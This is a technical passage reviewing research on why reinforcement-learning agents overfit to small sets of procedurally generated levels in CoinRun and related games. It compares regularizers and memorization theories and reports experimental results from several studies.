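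Choosing the best of several settings also tends to exaggerate its benefit. In the main experiment, the hard-test scores of IMPALA agents trained on 500 levels had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so an average of three runs has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If five settings were equally good, the one with the highest average would by chance look about one point better than it really was. This bias is much too small to explain an effect of ten points, but it could explain a small difference between two methods.

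### Combining the methods

Cobbe and colleagues found that combining the L2 penalty, the coloured rectangles and batch normalization did only slightly better on new levels than using any of them alone. They suggest that the methods may address similar causes of overfitting. For example, if the L2 penalty already stops an agent from relying on small background details, hiding those details with rectangles would add little.

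Lack of room for improvement is a less likely explanation. The agents started 41 points below the unbounded agents on the hard test, so three methods with separate effects could have added up to a large gain.

Adding random actions to the other methods helped little, and Cobbe and colleagues could not explain why. Each method may make learning harder in its own way, so an agent that often takes random actions and also sees partly covered images may need much more practice than it got. In the announcement, they listed better ways of combining regularizers as a topic for future research.

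### A second test on the same 500 levels

Igl and colleagues studied that question in 2019, using the same code, network and 500 training levels. They tested their agents on new levels of the highest difficulty. All their main agents trained with an L2 penalty and coloured rectangles, and some also used dropout or batch normalization.

Both additions made the agents worse on new levels, batch normalization more so. Agents with only the L2 penalty and rectangles did better than agents with all three methods that Cobbe and colleagues had combined. Igl and colleagues show these results as learning curves from three runs each and do not give final scores.

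The two studies appear to disagree about batch normalization because they made different comparisons. Cobbe and colleagues compared all three methods together with each method alone, and the combination did slightly better. They don't report results for the L2 penalty and rectangles without batch normalization. Igl and colleagues tested that pair with and without batch normalization and found that it did better without. Batch normalization can therefore help an otherwise unregularized agent and still hurt one that already has the other two methods.

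One possible reason, which Igl and colleagues mention, is that batch normalization changes the effect of an L2 penalty. Doubling all the weights in a convolutional layer doubles its outputs, but it also doubles their mean and standard deviation, so the normalized outputs stay almost the same. Shrinking the weights therefore has almost no effect on what the layer computes, but it makes the layer more sensitive to updates, because a change of a given size is larger relative to smaller weights. The L2 penalty then acts more like a higher learning rate than a limit on what the network can learn.

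Cobbe and colleagues applied dropout in several layers, while Igl and colleagues got better results by applying it only to the last hidden layer, with a probability of 0.2. But every version they tried performed well below the agents with only the L2 penalty and rectangles.

### How noise inside the network disrupts learning

Igl and colleagues think that dropout and batch normalization cause problems in reinforcement learning that do not arise in image recognition. An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, so a bad guess has no effect on the next picture. An agent's actions determine what it experiences next, and PPO also uses the network's outputs to judge those actions. Noise from dropout or batch normalization can therefore harm both the experience the agent collects and PPO's judgment of its actions.

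During play, noise can make the agent choose a bad action. If the character dies at the first pit, the agent collects no data from the rest of the level.

Noise can shift PPO's probability ratio as a change in the policy would. The ratio is an action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. Suppose a jump had a probability of 0.5 when the agent took it, but has a probability of 0.35 now because the dropout mask is different. The ratio is then 0.7, outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, even though the weights have not changed.

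Noise in the value estimates makes it harder to tell good actions from bad ones. PPO scores an action partly by how much the estimated value changes from one timestep to the next. On a level that takes 100 timesteps, the estimate might rise from near 0 to 1, or about 0.01 per timestep. If each estimate has an independent random error of 0.05, the difference between two of them has an error of about 0.07, seven times the typical change. PPO reduces this problem by averaging over many timesteps, but learning still becomes slower and less stable.

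*Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* gives a direct fix for the false changes in the ratio. The program saves the dropout mask for each action during play and applies the same mask when it updates the weights. The ratio then starts at exactly 1 and changes only when the weights change.

This account also suggests why random actions might help while dropout causes problems. Epsilon-greedy selection and a larger entropy bonus can lead to bad moves during play, but they don't add noise to the network's calculations, so the same image gives the same action probabilities and value estimate until the weights change. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

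### Selective noise injection

Igl and colleagues proposed *selective noise injection*, which uses noise only where it might reduce overfitting. The agent plays and estimates values without noise. PPO uses noise only when calculating how to change the policy.

Let $\bar{\pi}$ be the policy without noise and $\pi$ the policy with it. Let $G(\cdot)$ be the gradient that PPO calculates for either policy from noise-free play and noise-free value estimates. The method combines the two:

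$$G_{\text{combined}} = \kappa\, G(\bar{\pi}) + (1-\kappa)\, G(\pi)$$

The gradient without noise is more stable, which helps most at the start of training, while the one with noise provides the regularization. With $\kappa = 0.5$ the two count equally, and with $\kappa = 1$ only the noise-free gradient remains. For dropout, "noise-free" means that one mask stays fixed through all the updates on a batch, because Igl and colleagues got better results that way than by switching off the masks.

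They also measured how much the policy used during play differed from the one used in the updates. The difference was smaller without noise, which is consistent with their explanation. With noise, it was much larger for dropout than for the information bottleneck, an existing method that they adapted to agents trained with PPO. This may be why dropout worked best with $\kappa = 1$.

Selective noise injection made dropout less harmful, but dropout still did not help when combined with the L2 penalty and rectangles. Disrupted learning therefore can't be the only problem with dropout. Igl and colleagues suggest that dropout may add too little benefit beyond the other two methods to outweigh its remaining drawbacks.

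### The information bottleneck

An *information bottleneck* limits how much detail about a picture the network can use to choose an action. Igl and colleagues placed it at the last hidden layer. Instead of passing on fixed values, the layer gives a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each value, and the network draws the actual value at random from that normal distribution. Training adds a cost to the quantity that PPO minimizes:

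$$\beta \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

A value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 adds no penalty, but if it has that distribution for every picture, it carries no information. To pass on the information that there is a pit ahead, the layer has to shift the mean or reduce the spread, and both increase the penalty. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the penalty for that value is about 2.3 before multiplying by $\beta$. The network therefore tends to keep only details that improve its choice of actions enough to outweigh the penalty. The best value of $\beta$ in CoinRun was 0.0001.

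Igl and colleagues expected the bottleneck to be most useful early in training. A new agent often dies near the start, so it sees little variety and can easily learn to rely on a coincidence. They first tested this idea on an artificial classification task. Each training example contained two clues to the correct answer, only one of which also worked in the test. All the networks learned the training examples perfectly, but when there were few examples, the network with the bottleneck made better predictions on the test than those with other regularizers.

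CoinRun agents trained with the bottleneck, selective noise injection, the L2 penalty and coloured rectangles did clearly better on new hard levels than agents trained with only the L2 penalty and rectangles. Using both the noisy and noise-free gradients, with $\kappa = 0.5$, worked better than using only the noise-free one, so the noise seems to have helped.

Without the L2 penalty and rectangles, the bottleneck sped up learning, but the agents still overfit eventually, and their test score began to fall as training continued. The bottleneck seems to help agents find useful features early in training, and the other two methods seem to limit memorization later, which would explain why the three work well together.

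The printed numbers come from a different game, Multiroom, in which the agent has to find its way through one to three rooms connected by doors. The layout changes every episode, so the agent can't memorize a fixed training set and must learn skills that apply to many layouts to succeed. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise injection solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. All the other agents solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts. This large difference, based on 30 runs, shows that the method helps agents learn general skills in the first place, but it doesn't measure how much the method reduces overfitting to 500 levels.

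### Later results with 500 levels

Other researchers have also trained on 500 CoinRun levels, though often with a different test. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) averaged several policies and scored 8.23 out of 10 on new levels. A combination of batch normalization, an L2 penalty and Cutout scored 7.99, and training on an unbounded set of levels scored 9.05. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested on new graphics and reached 58.7%, compared with 39.8% for Cutout. Neither paper's scores are comparable with the hard-test results of Igl and colleagues.

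*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* also starts from 500 CoinRun levels, but its agents keep learning when they move to harder levels. They outperformed the methods they were compared with, but the result reflects both how quickly they adapt and how well they play the harder levels before training on them.

More recent work mostly uses the Procgen games, commonly training on 500 levels in hard mode. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains on 500 levels of each of eight games and tests on the full range of levels. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses 500 hard levels to test a penalty that favours simpler functions, much as an L2 penalty favours smaller weights. The penalty raised final scores on new levels in Dodgeball,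 Fruitbot and Starpilot and sped up learning in Jumper, but the experiment did not include CoinRun.

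## Why agents memorize small sets of levels

PPO trains an agent to succeed on its training levels, which the agent can do by learning the game or by memorizing those levels. More training levels, a deeper network and regularization all help CoinRun agents play new levels, but these results don't explain why agents trained on few levels so often memorize them. Several groups have tried to explain this.

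### A familiar level rewards different play

A level stays the same between visits, so Bertran and colleagues treat it as a fixed map from sequences of actions to outcomes. The same actions always lead to the same pictures and the same reward. With seven actions, an episode of 50 timesteps has $7^{50}$ possible sequences, or about $1.8 \times 10^{42}$, but each sequence has only one outcome.

The agent can reliably predict what lies beyond the edge of the picture only on a level it recognizes. Bertran and colleagues compare this to speedrunning, in which a human player who has memorized a level finishes it as fast as possible.

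One of their examples is a running jump towards a landing spot that the agent can't see. Suppose that jumping at once gets the character to the coin in 50 timesteps, while a careful route takes 60. Across all the levels the generator can make, the landing spot is safe 80% of the time and has a saw on it otherwise. With a coin worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, which these researchers used, the expected returns are:

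| Plan | On a new level | On a level the agent knows is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | $0.8 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 0.48$ | $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ |
| Careful route | $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ | $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ |

An agent that can't tell levels apart should take the careful route. An agent that recognizes its training levels should jump in the safe ones and take the careful route in the others, which raises its average return from 0.55 to 0.59. If it then meets a new level that looks like one of the safe ones, it jumps, and its expected return falls to 0.48.

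Bertran and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses the identity of the level does at least as well on the training levels as any policy that ignores it, but can do worse on new levels. Training for a high score on a finite set of levels therefore favours policies that identify the level whenever doing so raises that score.

An agent can identify a level from its appearance, such as the background theme, or from its layout. If only one training level has two monsters before the first platform, the agent can recognize that level by those monsters. The agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained had no memory, so they had to rely on the current picture. An agent with memory can also use what it saw earlier.

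A second example, with a row of slot machines, shows how much an agent can gain by recognizing levels. Suppose there are seven machines, one of which pays out 60% of the time and the others 20%. The best general policy always plays the good machine and wins on 60% of turns. But in a fixed level, each machine's result on every turn is already set, and at least one machine pays out on about 90% of turns. A player who has memorized the results can win on all of those turns, mostly by playing bad machines. The same sequence of plays wins on only about 34% of turns in a new level.

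*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) describes the same problem at test time. A limited set of training levels leaves the agent uncertain about how unseen levels behave, so a new level contains hidden information even if the picture shows everything in the game. The best policy for the test accounts for that uncertainty, as the careful route does, but ordinary training gives an agent no reason to do so on levels it already knows.

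### A limit on the size of the gap

Bertran and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the generalization gap. If $n$ is the number of training levels and the value of any policy lies between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, then on average over random training sets

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{n}\, I}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the training set and the policy, which measures how much an observer could learn from the finished policy about which levels were in the set. If training produced the same policy for every training set, both $I$ and the bound would be zero.

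The formula has $I$ outside the square root in the paper's main text but inside it in the proof. The proof's version is correct, because it follows from a general theorem in learning theory that also has the information term inside the root. Halving the information therefore lowers the bound by about 29%, whereas it would halve the bound if $I$ were outside the root.

Success rates run from 0 to 1, so subtracting a half from each gives $C = 1$ and a bound of $\sqrt{2I/n}$. Quadrupling the number of levels would halve the bound if the information stayed constant, but agents can store more when they have more levels to learn from. If a policy holds more than half a nat of information per level (about 0.7 bits), the bound exceeds 100 percentage points and rules nothing out.

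Bertran and colleagues don't report a value of $I$ for their agents, but the bound also works in reverse. A measured gap implies that the policy holds at least $n \times \text{gap}^2/2$ nats of information about its training set. For the baseline agents of Cobbe and colleagues, this gives:

| Level count | Gap (points) | Minimum information (nats) | Minimum per level (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.66 | 5.3 | 0.053 |
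| 500 | 27.31 | 18.6 | 0.037 |
| 4,000 | 11.83 | 28.0 | 0.007 |
| 16,000 | 1.66 | 2.2 | 0.0001 |

These are minimums, and the true amounts could be far larger. The measured gaps didn't follow a simple square-root curve. Under such a curve, going from 100 to 500 levels would have cut the gap from 33 points to 15, but it only fell to 27. Between 4,000 and 16,000 levels, the gap fell much faster than the curve would predict.

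### Testing the theory on 500 levels

To discourage tricks that work on only a few levels, Bertran and colleagues divided 500 CoinRun levels into ten groups. One network processed the pictures for all ten groups, but each group had its own policy output. The agent acted according to the average of the ten policies, both in training and in the test. A blind jump that works in one group gets little probability in the average unless the other policies also make it likely.

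All their agents used the convolutional layers of IMPALA-CNN followed by a memory unit, and getting the coin was worth 10:

| Agent | Return on training levels | Return on new levels | Extra timesteps on training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | n/a |
| L2 penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 1.3 |
| L2 penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 3.3 |
| Average of ten policies | 9.54 | 8.23 | 2.7 |
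| Unbounded levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 4.7 |

The averaged policies closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the agent trained on unbounded levels. Their lead over the L2 penalty with Cutout is less convincing, because the scores differ by 0.24 and each has a reported uncertainty of about 0.2. Their lead over the L2 penalty alone is clearer, at 0.74, and that comparison is fairer because the averaged policies used the same penalty and no Cutout.

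A control experiment gives better evidence that the averaging itself helps. The agents did worse on new levels when each group's policy collected its own experience than when the average of the policies collected it.

The last column of the table tests the speedrunning idea by comparing each agent's time to reach the coin, in episodes where it succeeded, with the baseline's. On the training levels, the agent with unbounded levels was 4.7 timesteps slower than the baseline, or about 10% of a typical episode. On new levels it was only 1.5 timesteps slower. The baseline's speed advantage was therefore larger on the training levels, as the theory predicts, though the difference varied a lot from level to level.

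Speed probably mattered less in the original experiment. With a discount factor of 0.99, saving five timesteps raises the return by about 5%, but with the 0.999 that Cobbe and colleagues used, the gain is only 0.5%. The larger benefit of recognizing levels was survival, because an agent that remembers where the saws are succeeds more often. Agents trained on 100 levels did succeed more often in training than agents trained on an unbounded set.

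### Can the network tell which level it is playing?

If agents memorize by identifying levels, it should be possible to tell which level an agent is in from its network's activations. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DRED* with PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. They trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from the activations of the last layer shared by the policy and the value estimate. The classifier was right 49% of the time on average across the 16 games and 22.3% of the time in CoinRun, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

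Accuracy ranged from 12% in Leaper to 92% in Miner. Across games and training methods, the amount of information about the level had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalization gap. In Heist, where accuracy was 78%, agents scored 8.0 on training levels and 2.9 on new ones. In Leaper, they scored about the same on both.

A correlation doesn't show that identifying levels causes the gap, so a further experiment is more useful. Garcin and colleagues changed how often the agents practised on each level. One method favoured levels where the value estimates were still poor, and another favoured levels that the classifier found hard to name. The CoinRun results were:

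| Choice of levels during training | Classifier accuracy (%) | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 22.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Favour poor value estimates | 14.1 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Favour hard-to-name levels | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

In CoinRun, making levels harder to identify halved the gap between scores on training levels and new ones without lowering the training score, as the theory predicts. But an agent can also lose information about levels just by learning less. Across all 16 games, favouring levels that were hard to identify made agents much worse on training levels and slightly worse on new ones.

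In Bigfish, many levels look alike, but some have distinctive backgrounds. An agent that recognizes one of these levels can predict when and where fish will appear. Training more often on levels with poor value estimates cut the classifier's accuracy from 67% to 17% and raised the score on new levels from 4.2 to 11.5.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the pressure to identify levels partly to PPO's value estimates. An agent usually needs to see only the next obstacle to decide whether to jump, but to predict the return exactly, it has to know how far away the coin is and what lies in between, most of which is off screen. It can get this information by recognizing the level. In the usual setup, the policy and the value estimate share one network, so whatever the network learns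 about level identity for the value estimate is also available to the policy.

They tested this by using separate networks for the policy and the value estimate. Compared with a shared network, the policy network held 20% less information about the level and the value network held 35% more. Scores improved on both training and new levels. The separate networks also scored higher than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra size doesn't explain the improvement.

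The total amount of information a policy network holds about levels is an incomplete guide to overfitting. Garcin and colleagues also studied Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO that trains the policy's network to predict values as well. This extra training increased the network's information about levels, yet the agents played new levels better. The benefit appeared only when the extra training used large, varied batches of play. The researchers conclude that value information helps when it applies across levels and hurts when it is specific to one.

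Classifier accuracy is a useful sign of memorization, but it can't replace the $I$ in Bertran's bound, even though both papers by Garcin and colleagues connect the two. The classifier tests how well the network distinguishes its training levels. With only one training level, there is nothing to distinguish, so that information is zero and the formula would give a gap of zero. Yet the Zelda agent that Justesen and colleagues trained on a single level did very badly on others.

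Some agents learn almost nothing that helps them outside their training levels. In a 2026 experiment with 200 levels of Heist, Keshari extended training from 8 million to 25 million timesteps and also used more parallel copies of the game. The score on training levels rose to 6.94, well above the 3.54 that random play earned there, while the score on new levels stayed close to that of random play.

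### Clues that track progress

Agents can also memorize by following a clue that happens to change as they advance. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. Their main example is the Sonic agent that relied on the timer.

The researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, to find the problem. The maps highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. The clouds and textures slide backwards as Sonic runs forward. The researchers then covered the scoreboard, which includes the timer, with a black rectangle during training. The average score on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. Scores varied by about 40 between runs, so the improvement is probably real.

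The gain from removing the timer is also small. The agents trained until they scored about 5,000 on the training levels, so most of the gap remains when they score 1,250 on new levels. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test began from several starting points in each level. But the timer clearly wasn't the main obstacle to playing new levels. Without it, agents could still use the background or recognize the layout.

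To study such clues separately, Song and colleagues built artificial tasks in which the rules never change and only the appearance does. Each observation combines a part that looks the same on every level with a part that varies between levels:

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the true situation, $f$ produces the reliable part, $g_\theta$ produces the part specific to level $\theta$, and $h$ combines them. Each part can contain enough information to choose the right action, but only the reliable part remains useful on a new level.

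In the simplest of these tasks, both parts are scrambled copies of the situation, and $f$ scrambles it the same way in every level. With one training level, the agent can use either copy or any mixture of the two. Song and colleagues worked out that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, reaches the solution with the smallest weights if it starts from zero. In that solution, the reliable copy supplies a share of $m/(m+1)$ after training on $m$ levels, which is half with one level and about 91% with ten. Extra levels help because the unreliable copy is scrambled differently in each one, while the same way of using the reliable copy works in all of them.

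CoinRun has no timer, and its levels differ in layout as well as appearance, so this mechanism can explain only part of the overfitting. The coloured rectangles from the previous section are consistent with this explanation because they make background clues less reliable.

### Do larger networks prefer simpler solutions?

Song and colleagues also suggest why larger networks might overfit less. When many sets of weights fit the training levels equally well, gradient descent tends towards some of them, such as those with small weights, even though the objective has no term that favors them. Researchers call this *implicit regularization*, and Song and colleagues argue that adding layers or widening them strengthens the effect.

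The cleanest evidence comes from networks made only of linear layers. Several such layers in a row can't compute anything that one couldn't, but adding layers still reduced the generalization gap in a simulated control task and made the combined weights smaller. The explanation must lie in how training finds a solution, because the possible solutions are the same.

The researchers then showed agents only the unreliable part of each observation, so that they could succeed only by memorizing. In one control task, Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA-CNN could memorize two but not five, and IMPALA-Large couldn't memorize even two. The two IMPALA networks thus memorized fewer levels than Nature-CNN, although they generalize better in CoinRun.

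However, that ordering can't fully explain IMPALA-CNN's advantage in CoinRun. When trained on 100 levels, IMPALA-CNN solved 99.4% of its training episodes but did no better than Nature-CNN on new levels, so it evidently memorized a hundred levels of a real game easily.

Direct CoinRun tests of network size have also given mixed results. Song and colleagues trained simple networks without convolutional layers on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and larger ones did better on new levels. But these agents trained on unlimited levels, so they had no fixed set to memorize. The result shows that larger networks learned to play better, which may have little to do with memorizing less.

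When agents trained on 100 levels, the size of their networks did not reliably predict their scores on new levels. AlexNet, a large image-recognition network, scored 10 out of 10 on its training levels and 3.0 on new ones. Two versions of MobileNet, which was designed to be small enough for phones, scored 5.5 on new levels, the same as a ResNet with 152 layers. Zhang and colleagues had also found no clear benefit from larger networks in their mazes. Song and colleagues tried to predict the gap between training and new-level scores from the size of the weights, using formulas from research on image classifiers, but the formulas worked poorly. Implicit regularization is well supported in the artificial tasks, but the evidence that it controls memorization in CoinRun is weak.

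### What networks respond to as the level count grows

In the interpretability study mentioned earlier, researchers examined what the networks detect. The agents in that study kept a training success rate above 99% at every level count. The researchers trained two networks for each of seven level counts and picked out eight features from each network. A feature here is a pattern of activity inside the network that affects its value estimate. Two researchers judged how often each feature responded to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense.

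| Training levels | Success on new levels, two networks (%) | Features judged interpretable, average (%) | Range of the four ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8 and 64.1 | 20 | 4–53 |
| 300 | 67.0 and 67.6 | 13 | 6–23 |
| 1,000 | 74.9 and 73.5 | 14 | 10–21 |
| 3,000 | 89.9 and 90.4 | 35 | 24–45 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 and 97.4 | 68 | 54–90 |
| 30,000 | 98.7 and 98.9 | 85 | 75–90 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 and 99.4 | 84 | 70–96 |

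When the agent was trained on 100 levels, the network's features focused on background objects that have no effect on the game. Its value estimate also rose smoothly through each episode, which the researchers take as a sign that the network had memorized how many timesteps were left in the level. If the estimate were based on what is in view, it should instead fall when the agent reaches a dangerous pit and rise after the agent crosses it.

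This fits the other accounts. Background objects can identify a level and show how far the character has gone, and the agent needs both to estimate value accurately. The agent seems to use these objects as a substitute for a timer, which the screen doesn't show.

When agents were trained on many levels, their features corresponded to coins, saws, monsters and platforms. The researchers propose that such features usually appear when training is varied enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies how objects are arranged but uses only a handful of pictures for them, and the researchers found clear features only in the layer that detects objects.

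"Understanding RL Vision" also tested whether these features mattered in a network trained on endless new levels, by changing its weights so that it no longer responded to the feature for saws. Deaths from saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed, which is good evidence that the network used the feature to avoid saws. The paper did not repeat the test on the network trained on 100 levels, so the claim that this network relied on background objects rests on the maps and the shape of the value estimate.

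The interpretability ratings are much less reliable than the success rates. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Neither knew the number of levels in advance, but they could have guessed it from how smooth the value estimate was. They also stopped rating once the trend looked clear, which can exaggerate a trend. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and their hypothesis as "highly unproven".

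Success on new levels rose most between 1,000 and 3,000 training levels, by 16 percentage points, while the share of interpretable features rose most between 3,000 and 10,000. With 3,000 training levels, the agents already succeeded on 90% of new levels, but only about a third of their features were rated interpretable. Agents can apparently play new levels fairly well before people can interpret most of their features.

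### Do these accounts predict thousands of levels?

None of the accounts predicted that CoinRun agents would need thousands of levels rather than hundreds. Bertran's bound depends on an amount of information that nobody knows before training. The interpretability researchers list how much variety a network needs as an open question.

The theorem by Song and colleagues gives numbers only for its artificial task, where the error from using the unreliable copy falls by about 96% between one training level and ten. Another error takes more levels to remove. Training never corrects starting weights that affect only appearances absent from the training levels, and these weights can cause mistakes on new levels. With 10 useful dimensions in the observation and 1,000 irrelevant ones, this error nearly vanishes at 100 levels, the ratio of irrelevant to useful dimensions. Ten times as many irrelevant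 dimensions would require about 1,000 levels. The theorem assumes a linear policy and does not provide a way to calculate the ratio for CoinRun's images.

The blind jump suggests another way to reach such numbers. Suppose the agent can't distinguish between ledges of a certain kind, so it has to treat them all alike. Jumping at once then pays on the training levels if more than about 90% of those ledges are safe, since the careful route keeps $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ of the return. The true share is 80%, but a small sample can easily look safer than that:

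| Similar ledges in training | Chance that training favours the blind jump (%) | Levels needed if 1 in 10 has such a ledge | Levels needed if 1 in 100 has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 33 | 50 | 500 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 7 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 500 | 5,000 |

An agent can learn to handle common situations from a few hundred levels, but it needs thousands for rare ones. This would also explain why agents trained on 100 levels did fairly well on easier levels, which are shorter and have fewer obstacles, but failed on most hard ones.

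The calculation also shows that the number of levels an agent needs depends on its network. If the network distinguishes ledges by their background, it splits 50 examples into many groups of one or two and learns the wrong lesson from some of them. It needs fewer levels if it ignores the background, because it can then learn from all 50 examples together. To predict results for CoinRun this way, researchers would have to count how often each dangerous situation occurs in the generator's levels and measure which situations a given network treats as the same.

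## Whether other games and training sets gave the same result

The number of levels an agent needs should vary between games, because games differ in how often each dangerous situation comes up. Cobbe and colleagues repeated their main CoinRun experiment with two other games, CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes. Agents overfit in both, and closing the gap between training and test performance took far more levels in RandomMazes than in CoinRun.

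### Two games that need memory

In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered at random across the platforms of a level larger than those in CoinRun. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The episode ends when the character has every coin, dies (moving monsters are the main danger) or has used up 1,000 timesteps. The agent has to search for the coins and sometimes retrace its steps, so it helps to remember where it has been. The agent also has to work out the character's speed from earlier pictures, because the current picture doesn't show it.

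A RandomMazes level is a square maze between 3 and 25 squares wide. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with all the walls in place and removes them in random order, skipping any wall between two areas that are already connected. This leaves exactly one route between any two points. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 squares around it, and it gets a fixed reward if it reaches the goal within 500 timesteps. Nothing in the maze can kill it, so it fails only by running out of time. In all but the smallest mazes, the agent needs to remember which passages were dead ends.

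For both games, Cobbe and colleagues added a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer after IMPALA-CNN. An LSTM is a recurrent network that stores a list of numbers and updates each one at every timestep:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t$$

Here $c_{t-1}$ is the stored number, $\tilde{c}_t$ is a proposed new value, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are between 0 and 1. The network calculates $\tilde{c}_t$, $f_t$ and $i_t$ from the current picture and its own previous output. If $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, the stored number barely changes for many timesteps, so the network can use it to record something like "the left passage is a dead end".

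### How many levels the two games needed

Agents played Platforms for 2 billion timesteps, nearly eight times as long as CoinRun, because it is a much harder game. The scores are average points per episode over three repeats:

| Level count in Platforms | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap (points of score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
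| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unbounded | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

The RandomMazes agents played for 256 million timesteps, as in CoinRun, and their scores are success rates:

| Level count in RandomMazes | Success on training levels (%) | Success on unseen levels (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
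|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 | 23.96 |
| 2,000 | 93.57 | 74.08 | 19.49 |
| 4,000 | 92.94 | 77.79 | 15.15 |
| 8,000 | 98.47 | 83.33 | 15.14 |
| 16,000 | 99.19 | 87.49 | 11.70 |
| 32,000 | 98.62 | 93.07 | 5.55 |
| 64,000 | 98.64 | 97.71 | 0.93 |
| 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 | −0.04 |
| 256,000 | 98.97 | 99.21 | −0.24 |
| Unbounded | 98.83 | 99.36 | −0.53 |

Agents in RandomMazes needed 64,000 levels to bring the gap between training and test scores below one point, while IMPALA-CNN agents in CoinRun needed only 8,000. Each doubling from 1,000 to 64,000 mazes raised the test score by 4 to 6 points, so the agents did not suddenly begin to generalize at a particular number of levels.

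The mazes look much simpler than CoinRun levels, so visual complexity can't explain why agents needed more training levels for them. Cobbe and colleagues also saw similar overfitting with smaller images. They suspect the memory layer contributes to the overfitting and suggest that another kind of recurrent network might generalize better. An agent with memory can recognize a training maze from the passages it has already walked through, then go straight to the goal instead of searching. But the researchers changed the game and the network at the same time, so the results don't show how much of the extra overfitting came from each.

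In Platforms, as in CoinRun, agents with only a small gap between their scores on training levels and new levels could still do better if trained on more levels. With 6,400 levels the gap was only 0.33, well within the variation between repeats, yet the agents scored 4.5 points lower on new levels than agents trained on unlimited levels. These agents had not finished learning. With unlimited levels, the average score levelled off at about 20 after roughly 6 billion timesteps.

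### Why training scores fell and then rose

In Platforms, the training score dropped from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600. As in CoinRun, the drop probably came from less practice on each level. The rise is more surprising because practice per level kept shrinking, and because in image recognition a larger training set usually makes the training examples harder to fit.

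Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an *implicit curriculum*. Platforms has no difficulty setting, but some of its levels are much easier than others, so an agent can progress from easy to hard ones as in CoinRun. An agent trained on few levels can do well by memorizing each one, but what it memorizes about one level doesn't help it on the others. Training on many levels makes it more likely to learn skills that work across the whole training set, which also raises its training score.

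They did not test this explanation. One way to test it would be to remove the easy levels from a large training set and see whether the score on the remaining levels falls.

Some indirect evidence comes from RandomMazes, where small mazes are naturally easier than large ones. Training success there was 92–94% with up to 4,000 levels and above 98% with 8,000 or more. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment without easy levels. The researchers picked one very hard level in each of eight games, including CoinRun, and trained PPO agents on that level alone. After 200 million timesteps, the agents' average score was zero in every game, because they never reached a reward to learn from.

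That experiment shows that easy levels can be essential, but a lack of them can't explain the low point in Platforms. A random set of 1,600 levels has about the same share of easy ones as a set of 400,000. The two sets differ in how much the agent gains by learning skills that carry over between levels. The rise in training scores is good evidence that skills carry over, but weaker evidence that they do so from easy levels to hard ones.

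### CoinRun in the Procgen benchmark

Procgen's version of CoinRun leaves out the squares that showed the character's speed in the original, although stacking four frames or adding an LSTM made little difference in most Procgen games. Procgen's version also has easy and hard modes, each with its own mix of levels.

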